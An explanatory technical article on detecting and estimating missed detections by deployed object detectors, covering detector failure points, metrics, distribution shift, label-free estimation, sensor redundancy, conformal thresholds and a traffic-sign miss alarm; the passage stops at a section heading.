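# Monitoring object detectors for missed detections after deployment

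## What a missed detection is and why testing before release is not enough

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image or a laser scan, draws a box around each object it finds, and gives each box a class ("car", "pedestrian") and a score. Driverless cars, robots and surveillance systems run detectors at an early stage, and their later software works mostly from the list of boxes. A missed detection, also called a miss or a false negative, is a real object for which the detector reports no matching box.

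Suppose a car approaches a junction with a stop sign that is plainly visible in the camera image. The detector returns boxes for two parked cars but none for the sign. The planner, the program that chooses the car's speed and path, gets the same list of objects it would get if there were no sign, so the car drives on.

Before release, developers find such errors by comparing the detector's boxes with labels, which record what objects are actually in each image and where. People usually make these labels by hand, and after release nobody labels new images as they arrive. Monitoring is the attempt to find misses after release, either with a monitor, a separate program that judges the detector while it is in use, or with labels that people later add to a sample of the images.

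### Where a detector loses an object

A detector produces its list of boxes in several steps, and it can lose an object at most of them. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced missed objects through two well-known designs, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to find where the detector lost each one.

First, a neural network turns the pixels into activations (or feature maps), grids of numbers that respond to edges, textures and parts of things. From these the detector derives candidate boxes, places where an object might be. RetinaNet takes a dense grid of them, 163,206 for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. Faster R-CNN uses a small extra network to pick the 1,000 most promising. If no candidate lies over the stop sign, the detector misses the sign. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings,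 stresses that improving the later steps cannot recover a candidate that the detector never generated.

One component then adjusts the edges of each candidate for a tighter fit, while another gives it a confidence score for every class and for "background". The adjustment can push a box off its object. The scoring can put the object in the wrong class, or rate every candidate over it as background. The detector then discards boxes that score below a threshold, which Miller and colleagues set at 0.3. Finally, it removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several boxes of one class overlap strongly. If that box is badly placed, the detector discards the well-placed box and keeps one that fits too poorly to count.

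On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. The misses divided as follows.

| What happened to the missed object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box lay over it | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The adjustment moved the box off it | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Every candidate over it scored as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| It scored as another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
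| A badly placed box displaced the good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

In most cases, the detector had a box over the object but scored it too low. That is encouraging for anyone building a monitor, because the detector still held some evidence of the object when it reported nothing. These proportions do not hold on other images, though. On images from robots underground, background scoring caused 83% to 95% of the misses, and on images of household objects that a person turned in front of a robot, confusion between classes was the main cause. Both detector designs are also old. Detectors in the newer DETR family, which *RT-SDGOD* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied, predict a set of boxes directly and skip the removal of duplicates, so the last row of the table does not apply to them.

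### Counting misses

Whether a detector's box matches an object depends on intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detector's box and the labeled box divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a sign's labeled box is 40 by 40 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Most tests count a match if the IoU is at least 0.5 and the class is correct. If the box is 20 pixels off, the IoU falls to 0.33, and the test records both a false detection and a miss, even though the detector responded to the sign.

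Suppose a street image contains four cars and two pedestrians. The detector produces five boxes: four "car" boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and one "pedestrian" box with a score of 0.70. The first three car boxes match cars, the fourth is on a rubbish container, and the pedestrian box matches a pedestrian. The detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds, is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

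Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard summary metric. For each class, one ranks the boxes from highest score to lowest, notes precision and recall after each box, and takes the area under the resulting curve. For cars, precision stays at 100% up to the highest recall reached, 75%, so the area is 0.75. The same method gives 0.50 for pedestrians, and the mAP is the mean of the two, 0.625. Benchmarks compute mAP over a whole test set, and some also average over several IoU requirements; "mAP50" means a single requirement of 0.5.

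Suppose the box on the container had scored 0.99 instead of 0.60. The detector would still miss the same car and pedestrian, but mAP would fall to 0.53 under the usual rule for smoothing the curve, because a false box would now rank first. mAP can therefore fall without any new misses. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, add that mAP covers all score thresholds, so it does not directly give the miss rate at the one threshold a deployed detector uses. *LFA* (2026), a paper on monitors for automated driving, warns that averaging over classes can hide individual missed objects.

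### Why a miss is silent

Other software can check the box on the container because it has a position and a size. It can test whether the box persists in the next frames and whether the laser scanner measures anything solid there. A miss provides no box to check, and as Taylor and colleagues write, "a miss leaves no trace at run time". A miss is also usually the more serious error, since a false detection may cause needless braking, while a missed pedestrian may lead to a collision.

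Lowering the threshold reduces misses because fewer boxes are discarded, but it can also let through many false ones. Taylor and colleagues wanted the detector YOLOv8x to miss no more than 20% of objects on BDD100K, a large driving dataset. With a threshold fitted to clear days, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for the night images brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image, which seems too many for any planner to drive on. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, also found that a threshold suited to one condition did not suit another. The misses of a traffic-sign detector at least doubled in simulated rain and fog.

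### Why a good test score does not carry over

A test score measures how well a detector performs on images like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the images developers used to train and test a detector and the images it processes in use. Deshmukh and colleagues list several sources: appearance (light, weather, the camera), the frequency of each class, and context, such as how large, crowded or hidden the objects are. All of these change while the detector's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed until the next update.

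A change of place and camera alone can make a detector less accurate. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, trained a Faster R-CNN on one driving dataset, KITTI, where it reached an mAP of 66 out of 100. On two other driving datasets it scored about 44. Faster R-CNN is dated, but newer detectors still show large drops.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (November 2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. YOLO11m had the best mAP50 of the five on clear days, 0.68. Its score fell to 0.52 in rain and in snow, and to 0.32 at night, a relative drop of 54%. Fog did not lower its score. The night score gives buses and trucks the same weight as cars, although the night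 images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. The score for cars alone fell by 22%, and the score for pedestrians by 35%. ACDC was also recorded on different roads and with different cameras from BDD100K, and the comparison includes no clear-weather ACDC images, so darkness may not account for the whole drop.

The pedestrian results at night are the most relevant to monitoring. The detector's recall fell from 55% to 36%, while its precision barely changed, from 75% to 74%. Anyone who had checked only the pedestrian boxes it produced would have noticed almost no difference.

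Zhang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in DETR-type detectors. As they made artificial disturbances stronger, misses rose steadily while false detections fell slightly. When trained only on clear days, one such detector, RF-DETR, missed 8.6% of objects on clear days, 11.9% on clear nights, 26.7% on rainy nights and 28.6% in fog. Fog was therefore the worst condition in this benchmark, although it was harmless in the other. The two studies used different images, detectors and measures, but a developer who had tested in only one of these fogs would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

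Tests also measure miss rates poorly for rare objects, because they contain too few examples. YOLO11m found 5 of the 22 trucks in the night images of Mahin and colleagues. One truck more or less would have changed its recall by almost five percentage points. Even if it had found all 22, its true miss rate could still have been as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a detector misses fewer than one truck in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 independent examples with no misses. Real bad-weather datasets are small. DAWN, which covers fog, rain, snow and sand, has 1,027 images for all classes together.

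The test labels are also incomplete. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) had experts look for visible objects missing from the labels of four standard datasets. The labels lacked 11.1% of the objects in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI, although the KITTI figure includes regions that the dataset deliberately leaves out of scoring. Many of the missing objects are small or half-hidden. Overlooking an unlabeled object does not lower a detector's score, and finding one can count as a false detection. Correcting the labels left the ranking of detectors largely unchanged, so the gaps mainly distort the absolute scores, which a safety argument relies on.

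A software update can also make a detector miss objects that it used to find. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for a case that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. The paper studied classifiers, but the idea also applies to detectors. If an old detector finds 90 of 100 signs and the new one finds 92, the new one may have gained all ten that the old one missed and lost eight that it used to find. The average improves, but a car that has passed a junction safely for a year may fail there after the update. Updates can also change the rest of the driving software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, concerns Waymo driverless taxis that stopped for school buses and then set off too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the affected software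 from the release of August 20, 2025. This was a fault in the taxis' behaviour, and the recall does not attribute it to a missed detection.

### What a monitor can answer, and what to do with the answer

Monitors differ in what they try to detect. The most specific ones check whether the detector has missed an object at a particular place in the image. The sign alarm in *Did You Miss the Sign?* does this by flagging a region where the detector has reported nothing but probably should have.

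A coarser question is whether the current frame is unreliable, and the answer depends on how "unreliable" is defined. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls a frame unsafe if it contains any person without a matching box, and ignores all other classes. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) instead flags frames whose mAP falls below a cut-off. These definitions can give different results for the same frame. If the detector correctly boxes nineteen of twenty people, the frame is unsafe under the first definition but still has a high mAP. The mAP can also be poor when the detector finds every person, if it adds a few high-scoring false boxes.

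The broadest question is how well the detector performs overall across a stretch of road, a night or a whole fleet. Researchers try to answer it from unlabelled images, which they call label-free performance estimation. The monitor in *Online Monitoring* predicts the mAP over windows of ten frames, because the mAP of single frames fluctuates between nearly identical images and would set off needless alarms. Such an estimate can show an operator that the detector is no longer fit for the conditions, but not whether it has missed a particular pedestrian.

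When an alarm concerns a particular region of the image, the system can check that region again, for instance by running the detector on an enlarged crop of it. Rahman and colleagues suggest this for missed signs, and add that a system whose alarms become frequent could ask a person to take over. An alarm about a whole frame doesn't identify a region to recheck, so the system has to respond more generally, by slowing down, querying a remote operator, or beginning what Zimmermann and colleagues call a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Handing control to a driver takes time, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so a handover helps little with a sign that is already close and more when fog is setting in.

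The simplest response to an alarm is to store the frame for people to label later. This doesn't help the car at that moment, but it remains useful even if many alarms are false, and it gradually collects the rare cases that the test set lacked.

### The monitor's own errors

A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, which is a warning when the detector has missed nothing, or it can fail to flag a real miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of frames without a miss on which the alarm sounds. Recall and precision apply to both alarms and detectors, so the two uses are easy to confuse. The alarm's recall is the share of frames with a miss that it flags, and its precision is the share of its warnings that are right.

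If 100 of 1,000 frames contain a miss, an alarm with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 80 of those 100 frames and 45 of the other 900, so its precision is 64%. If 100 of 10,000 frames contain a miss, the same recall and false-alarm rate produce 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and precision drops to 14%. A better detector therefore lowers its monitor's precision, because there are fewer misses to find. At ten frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Zimmermann and colleagues name alarm fatigue, the tendency of people to stop heeding a warning that is usually wrong, as a key challenge for such monitors.

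Most monitors produce a continuous score and raise an alarm when it passes a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misses but also raises more false alarms. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen frame with a miss scores higher than a randomly chosen frame without one. If two frames with misses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the frame with the miss scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike precision, the AUROC does not depend on how rare misses are. In the example above, the alarm's precision fell from 64% on the 1,000 frames to 14% on the 10,000, but its AUROC would be the same on both sets, provided the added frames resembled the old ones.

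## Theory: what unlabelled images can and cannot reveal about misses

Recall, precision and AUROC all compare the output of a detector or an alarm with labels. After release, a monitor has only the new images, the detector's output on them, and whatever labelled images the developers kept. Without a further assumption, these do not determine the miss rate, because the same unlabelled images are consistent with many miss rates. Every method of estimating performance without labels therefore adds an assumption, and its estimates may be wrong where that assumption fails, which could happen at night, in fog or in a new city.

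### One set of images, two miss rates

In an invented example, developers label 1,000 patches cut from street images before release, and 200 of them show a pedestrian. Their detector reports a pedestrian whenever a patch contains a dark upright shape. Only 160 of the 200 pedestrian patches contain such a shape, so the detector misses 40 pedestrians. It also wrongly reports a pedestrian in 80 of the other 800 patches, where the shape is a post or a shadow.

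After release, 1,000 new patches arrive without labels, and 450 of them contain a dark upright shape, up from 240. The street may be busier. If pedestrians and backgrounds look as they did before, 80% of patches with a pedestrian and 10% of the rest contain a dark shape, so 500 of the new patches must show a pedestrian (0.8 × 500 + 0.1 × 500 = 450), and the detector misses 100 of them. Alternatively, dark shapes may have become more common but be as likely as before to be pedestrians. Then two thirds of the patches with a shape show a pedestrian, as do 40 in 760 of the rest, and the detector misses about 29. The images are identical in the two cases, so everything the detector computes from them is identical too. Labelling 100 of the patches without a dark shape would quickly distinguish the cases, because about 18 would show a pedestrian in the first case and about 5 in the second.

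Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved the general result for classifiers, models that assign one class to each input. Let x be an image and y its true label. Old labelled data show how x and y were related, and new unlabelled data show how often each kind of x now occurs. Neither gives p(y|x) under the new conditions, the probability of each label given the image. If the classifier can be any function, one can work out its accuracy on the new data if and only if the assumptions determine p(y|x) uniquely. The reason is that a method that gave the right accuracy for every classifier would also reveal the labels, since one could change a classifier's answer for a single kind of image and see whether its accuracy rose or fell.

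No single method therefore works for every kind of shift. The busier street is an example of label shift, in which the frequency of objects changes but their appearance does not. The other explanation is covariate shift, in which the frequency of each kind of image changes but p(y|x) does not. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the two shifts produce different error rates for every classifier, so a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one shift will get it wrong under the other. A detector must locate objects as well as classify them, so its errors are at least as hard to estimate as a classifier's.

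The covariate shift assumption requires that p(y|x) stays the same and that the new images are of kinds the labelled data already contained. The first condition is plausible for cameras as long as a person can still read the image, because a stop sign is a stop sign in any weather. The second fails in fog if the developers labelled no foggy images, because their data then don't show what a grey smudge in fog usually is.

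In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much a wrong assumption about the type of shift affects performance estimates, using customer records rather than images. Their model predicted which subscribers would leave a music service. They either made inactive users more common or simulated a fault that set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. One estimation method, importance weighting, assumes covariate shift and gives more weight to labelled examples of kinds that have become more common. Its estimate of the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall between 0 and 1) was off by 0.01 on average when inactive users became more common, but by 0.16 under the fault, where assuming no change would have given an error of 0.09. A method that treats every shift as a recording fault was off by 0.05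 under the fault and by 0.41 when inactive users became more common. Camera images can be ambiguous in the same way, since fewer visible pedestrians may mean an emptier street or a dirty lens.

Other methods make different assumptions. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made thousands of altered copies of labelled image sets, with new backgrounds, rotations and colours. They measured a classifier's accuracy on each copy and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from how far the copy's activations lie from those of the training images. The formula works on real images only if they differ from the training images in ways that resemble the artificial changes. Another approach runs two separately trained models on the new images and uses their disagreement rate as the error rate. This assumes that the models rarely make the same mistake.

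### Estimates from confidence scores

The simplest estimate is average confidence. For an image x, a classifier gives each class k a probability f_k(x), and its confidence in its answer is the largest of these. Over N unlabelled images,

estimated accuracy = (1/N) × Σ max_k f_k(x_i)

This is correct if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Developers can check calibration only on labelled images, and Garg and colleagues note that it seldom carries over to unfamiliar images.

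Their own method, average thresholded confidence, does not need scores that are true probabilities. It takes any score s(x) that tends to be higher for correct answers, such as the confidence itself, and finds a cut-off t on labelled validation images such that

share of validation images with s(x) < t = error rate on validation images

The estimate for new images is then

estimated error rate = share of new images with s(x) < t

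Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of the validation images, and 10% of all validation images score below 0.6. Five new images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 75%. Average thresholded confidence gives 80%, because four of the five scores are above 0.6.

The method assumes that low scores remain as common as errors. In a simplified model, Garg and colleagues gave a classifier one reliable feature and one that tends to accompany the right class. They proved that the estimate stays correct when the second feature becomes more or less misleading. But the estimated accuracy can be too high if the reliable feature loses its strongest values. Fog may cause this kind of change, since it weakens contrast across the whole image. The method still beat earlier methods on most image classification benchmarks.

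### Objects without a candidate box

Both formulas average over predictions. A classifier makes a prediction for every image, but a detector makes one only where it reports a box. The average score of the reported boxes therefore estimates the detector's precision and does not account for missed objects. If a detector reports two cars, each with a score of 0.95, and misses a stop sign, its average confidence is still 0.95.

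An estimate of misses has to use the candidate boxes that the detector discarded. Taylor and colleagues trained a small model to turn YOLOv8x's output for each box into a calibrated probability p that the box is a real object. They use p to decide which boxes to keep. If the user would accept λ false boxes to avoid one miss, the best rule is to keep a box when p is at least 1/(1+λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. Each box kept adds an expected 1 − p false detections, and each box dropped adds an expected p misses. So for the discarded boxes,

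expected misses = Σ p

For example, twenty discarded boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one expected miss. The calibration matches each object to at most one box, so duplicate boxes do not inflate the sum.

An object with no candidate box adds nothing to the sum, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a street contains 100 objects. The detector keeps correct boxes for 70, the calibrated scores of the discarded boxes add up to 15, and the remaining 15 objects have no candidate. The estimated total is then 85 objects, which gives a recall of 70/85, or 82%, when the true recall is 70%. In general, if a share u of all objects has no candidate, the estimated recall is the true recall divided by 1 − u. Taylor and colleagues found that 11% to 18% of objects matched no box even when they kept every box scoring at least 0.001. Shares of that size inflate the estimated recall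 by 12% to 22% in relative terms.

Calibration can also drift. On held-out BDD100K test images, the probabilities were off by only 0.11 percentage points on average. But in DAWN's fog images, boxes with a probability of about 9.1% were real 17% of the time, so summing the probabilities of such boxes would count little more than half of the real objects among them. Both errors here make the detector look better than it is.

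### The radar analysis of overconfidence

A radar detector avoids the problem of missing candidates because it divides the distance in front of it into cells and classifies each cell as either clutter (echoes from waves and other background) or a type of target. A missed target is therefore a misclassified cell, which still has a score. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why confidence-based performance estimates still tend to be too high under distribution shift.

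Their analysis uses optimal transport, which measures the distance between two distributions as the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. The error rate that average confidence predicts equals the distance between the detector's probabilities and its own final decisions. Each decision is the class with the highest probability, so no other set of labels could be closer to those probabilities, and the comparison favours the detector as much as possible. The true error rate must be at least as large as the gap between the class shares the detector reports and the real ones. If 10% of cells hold a target and the detector reports targets in 2%, at least 8% of its decisions are wrong.

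Suppose 100 of 1,000 cells each hold a target. In rough seas the detector misses 80 of these targets, makes no false reports, and is 98% confident in every decision. Its average confidence implies an error rate of 2%, but the true rate is 8%.

Zang and colleagues replace the detector's decisions with labels that match the class shares of the training data. If 10% of the training cells held targets, the method must label 100 of the 1,000 new cells "target". With two classes, each label carries a penalty equal to the probability that the detector gave to the other class, and the method chooses the labels with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is 0.02 for each of the 20 reported targets and each of the 900 cells labelled clutter. It is 0.98 for each of the other 80 cells, which the method must label "target" although the detector classed them as clutter. The resulting estimate is the average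 penalty, 9.7%, which is much closer to the truth. A second version counts only the cells whose penalty exceeds a threshold fitted on labelled data. Here it would give exactly 8% for any threshold between 0.02 and 0.98.

They tested both versions on recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, made hourly. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and applied it to the other 70. The table gives the average error of the estimated error rate in percentage points, with mild and severe failures weighted equally.

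| Estimate | Target or clutter | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The improvement is large, but it depends on class shares staying the same. If the rough sea had actually contained only 20 targets, the detector would have made no errors, yet optimal transport would still have predicted an error rate of 9.7%. The recordings are probably a weak test of this assumption because they came from one radar that watched the same area for less than three days. The assumption would often be false on roads. For example, a street has few pedestrians at three in the morning, and the method would wrongly treat the low pedestrian count as a sign of missed detections.

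### Counting with two detectors

A second detector can provide evidence about objects for which the first has no candidate box. A monitor can compare the two detectors' outputs object by object to flag individual misses, or compare their totals to estimate how many objects both missed.

Suppose a camera finds 900 objects on a stretch of road, a lidar (laser scanner) finds 800, and 760 objects appear on both lists. The camera found 760 of the lidar's 800, or 95%. If the lidar's objects are a fair sample of all objects, the camera also found 95% of the total. The total is therefore 900 / 0.95, or

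900 × 800 / 760 ≈ 947

The two lists together contain 940 different objects, and the formula implies that there are about 7 more that both sensors missed. This is the capture-recapture method, which Petersen devised in 1896 to count fish and Lincoln reinvented in 1930 for waterfowl (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*). Researchers mark the animals from a first catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

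The formula assumes that the two sensors miss objects independently. Suppose instead that both missed the same 60 objects, perhaps people half hidden behind parked vans. The true total is then 1,000 and the camera missed 100 of them, about twice as many as the estimate implied, so its recall is 90%. The mistake can't be detected from the three counts, because they are still 900, 800 and 760.

Shared blind spots always make the estimate too low. If two sensors have recalls r₁ and r₂ and miss objects independently, the share of objects that both find is r₁r₂. Sensors that tend to miss the same objects also tend to find the same ones, so this share rises to r₁r₂ + c, where c is positive. The formula then gives the true total multiplied by r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + c). In the example, r₁r₂ is 0.72 and c is 0.04. False boxes usually raise the estimate, because a reflection that only the lidar reports adds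 to the lidar's count but not to the overlap. The two errors may partly cancel, but measuring by how much requires labels.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured how strongly the errors of separate neural networks coincide. The networks classified small images and varied in training data, design and starting weights. Even the most different networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means independence and 1 means identical errors. The 60 shared misses in the example correspond to a correlation of only 0.33. At 0.60, the camera and lidar would both detect 792 objects, and the formula would put the camera's recall at 99% instead of 90%. Feeding the networks different simulated sensor views lowered the correlation but did not make the errors independent. These were toy classifiers, so 0.60 may not apply to a real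 camera and lidar, but the result shows that independence should not be assumed without evidence.

More sensors allow a richer model. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, consider which sensors report an object in a given area at each moment, and treat whether an object is really there as unknown. They then look for the detection and false-alarm rates that best explain how often each combination of reports occurs. Three sensors produce eight combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so seven are free to vary. If the sensors' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns: a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each sensor, and how often an object is present. The data are therefore just enough to solve for the rates, but not to check whether the errors are independent. Berk and colleagues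 state that the method finds the correct rates only if its model of dependent errors is adequate, and they leave measuring that dependence to future work. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared such estimates from five real sensors with labels from people and a high-resolution lidar. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but were not exact. That may be enough to notice a failing sensor, but it is too coarse to show that a miss rate meets a strict target.

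### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control approaches the problem from the other end. Instead of estimating the miss rate in use, it sets the detector's threshold beforehand so that the expected share of missed objects stays below a chosen level α. It needs n labelled calibration images that played no part in training. For each possible threshold τ, one computes the share of objects missed in each image and averages these shares to get R(τ). One then picks the highest threshold for which

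n/(n+1) × R(τ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

The term 1/(n+1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. For α = 20%, the average miss share on the calibration images may be at most 19.2% with 99 images and 11.1% with nine. The guarantee assumes that the next image comes from the same source as the calibration images. Any of the n + 1 images is then equally likely to be the new one, so the new image is no harder on average than the rest.

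Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extended the method to detectors in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. Their version first sets the confidence threshold, then adds margins to boxes and extra candidate classes. They stress that the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new images, not for any particular image. The average share of objects missed per image can also be much lower than the share missed overall. Suppose one image shows 20 people, of whom the detector misses ten, and nine other images show one person each, all found. The average miss share per image is 5%, but the detector has missed 10 of 29 people, or 34%.

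What a guarantee covers also depends on how a miss is defined. The two losses that Andéol and colleagues use in their main text for the threshold step compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so five boxes on rubbish containers would give zero loss in an image of five pedestrians. Taylor and colleagues instead count an object as found only if a box of the right class overlaps it sufficiently. Their guarantee therefore covers actual misses, including objects that match no box at any threshold. If such objects make up 15% of the total, no threshold can guarantee a miss share of at most 10%.

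Researchers have also applied the method outside driving. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses calibrated thresholds to control how often an alarm built on a detector fails to flag an image with fire or smoke. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Hulsman and colleagues applied the method to a detector for nodules in lung scans. With an allowed miss rate of 10%, the detector found 91% of the nodules that at least three readers had marked, with 2.25 false detections per scan. On the set with low agreement between readers, false detections rose to 118 per scan.

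The guarantee lapses when new images no longer come from the same source as the calibration images, because the symmetry is gone. Taylor and colleagues found that, with a threshold set on clear days, a detector missed far more than the permitted 20% of objects at night. Including bad weather in the calibration set is not enough if all conditions share one threshold. With a single threshold for DAWN's fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of 200 random data splits. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses at about 19%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

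Some versions of the guarantee allow for a shift, but they loosen the limit by an amount that depends on how different the new images are, and nobody knows that amount in practice. Using a separate threshold for each condition avoids this problem only if someone has labelled images from every condition and the car can recognise which one it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions.

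## An experiment with traffic signs: an alarm for signs the detector missed

In 2019, Rahman and colleagues built an alarm that uses a traffic-sign detector's internal activations to flag signs the detector missed. They believed it was the first method in robotic vision for finding missed objects. Miller and colleagues list an earlier one, from 2018, which looks for detections that are inconsistent over time or between the two cameras of a stereo pair. But the sign alarm seems to have been the first to use the detector's internal activations for this purpose.

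The alarm is based on the premise that when the detector misses a sign, the detector's feature maps usually still have high values at the sign's position. Rahman and colleagues call a patch of high values an excited region. Other things in the street also produce excited regions, so the alarm has to separate the regions that belong to missed signs from the rest, which they call imposters.

### From activations to an alarm

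The detector is SSD, which scores a fixed grid of candidate boxes much as RetinaNet does. Its base network produces 33 feature maps of 64 by 64 cells. Each map consists of several channels, which are grids that respond to different visual patterns, and the maps have 4,640 channels in total. For each image, the alarm works as follows.

1. It takes one of the 33 maps, which Rahman and colleagues picked by trial, and flattens it to two dimensions by keeping only the highest value that any channel has in each cell.
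2. It sets every cell above a cut-off to 1 and every other cell to 0.
3. It outlines each patch of 1s and draws a box around it.
4. It drops the patches where the detector has already reported a sign.
5. For each remaining region, it records the highest value that each of the 4,640 channels reaches inside the region.
6. A small neural network turns these 4,640 numbers into a score, and the alarm sounds if the score is high enough.

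Suppose a region covers six cells, and one channel has the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 2.4 there. The alarm keeps only the largest value, 2.4. Every region therefore yields 4,640 numbers whatever its size, so one classifier can handle them all, but the positions of the peaks are lost. Miller and colleagues call these cues "hand-crafted". People decided that high values mark the places worth checking, and only the last step is learned from data.

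Rahman and colleagues made the training labels for that step from labelled images. They converted the box around each excited region back to image coordinates and compared it with the real signs. A region counted as a missed sign if its IoU with a real sign was at least 0.5, and as an imposter otherwise.

This rule is strict for small signs because the grid is coarse. In a square image 1,280 pixels wide, each cell covers 20 by 20 pixels, so a sign of 40 by 40 pixels might fill exactly four cells. If the excited region is one column too wide, the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67, and the region counts as a missed sign. If it is also one row too tall, the IoU drops to 4/9, or 0.44, and the region counts as an imposter even though it covers the whole sign.

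### The test and its results

Rahman and colleagues trained both the detector and the alarm on 3,383 Belgian street images containing 3,663 signs. They tested both on another 1,850 Belgian images with 2,162 signs, and on 442 German images with 600 signs. They also made rainy and foggy copies of the test images, but not of the training images, with Automold, a program that adds weather effects to photographs.

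The detector discarded every box that scored below 0.5. It missed 25% of the Belgian signs in the unaltered images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog.

For comparison, they built two baselines that inspect the boxes the detector had discarded. Both run a separate image classifier, VGG16, on the pixels inside each box. In the first, the classifier distinguishes prohibitory, mandatory and danger signs. It classifies each box repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and consistent answers count as evidence of a real sign. In the second, the classifier learned from discarded boxes to tell which ones contained a sign. This is nearly the same task as the alarm's, but the classifier uses pixels instead of activations.

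The table gives the precision of each method on the Belgian images when its threshold is set for 80% recall.

| Belgian test images | Alarm | Baseline: sign classes | Baseline: discarded boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.97% | 28.87% | 48.96% |
| Simulated rain | 89.07% | 12.7% | 40.8% |
| Simulated fog | 76.5% | 9.0% | 26.0% |

On the German images, the alarm's precision at the same recall was 90.8% without weather effects, 82.98% in rain and 79.30% in fog. The alarm was not trained on any German images, so this is good evidence that its cues are not specific to Belgian streets. However, the detector did worse in Germany on two of the three groups of signs, with average precision falling from 0.86 to 0.74 for prohibitory signs and from 0.90 to 0.73 for danger signs. The extra misses would by themselves raise the alarm's precision.

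If every missed sign leaves exactly one excited region, the Belgian percentages correspond to roughly these counts for the 2,162 signs.

| | Unaltered | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the detector missed | 540 | 1,080 | 1,300 |
| Missed signs the alarm flagged | 430 | 860 | 1,040 |
| Missed signs the alarm did not flag | 110 | 220 | 260 |
| False alarms | 50 | 110 | 320 |

On this assumption, the detector and alarm together account for 95% of the signs in unaltered images, 90% in rain and 88% in fog, where the detector alone found only 40%.

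Precision was almost the same in rain as in unaltered images, even though false alarms doubled, because misses doubled too. In fog, the detector missed 2.4 times as many signs as in unaltered images, but false alarms rose more than sixfold, from about one in 38 images to one in six.

### Why a lower threshold does not solve the problem

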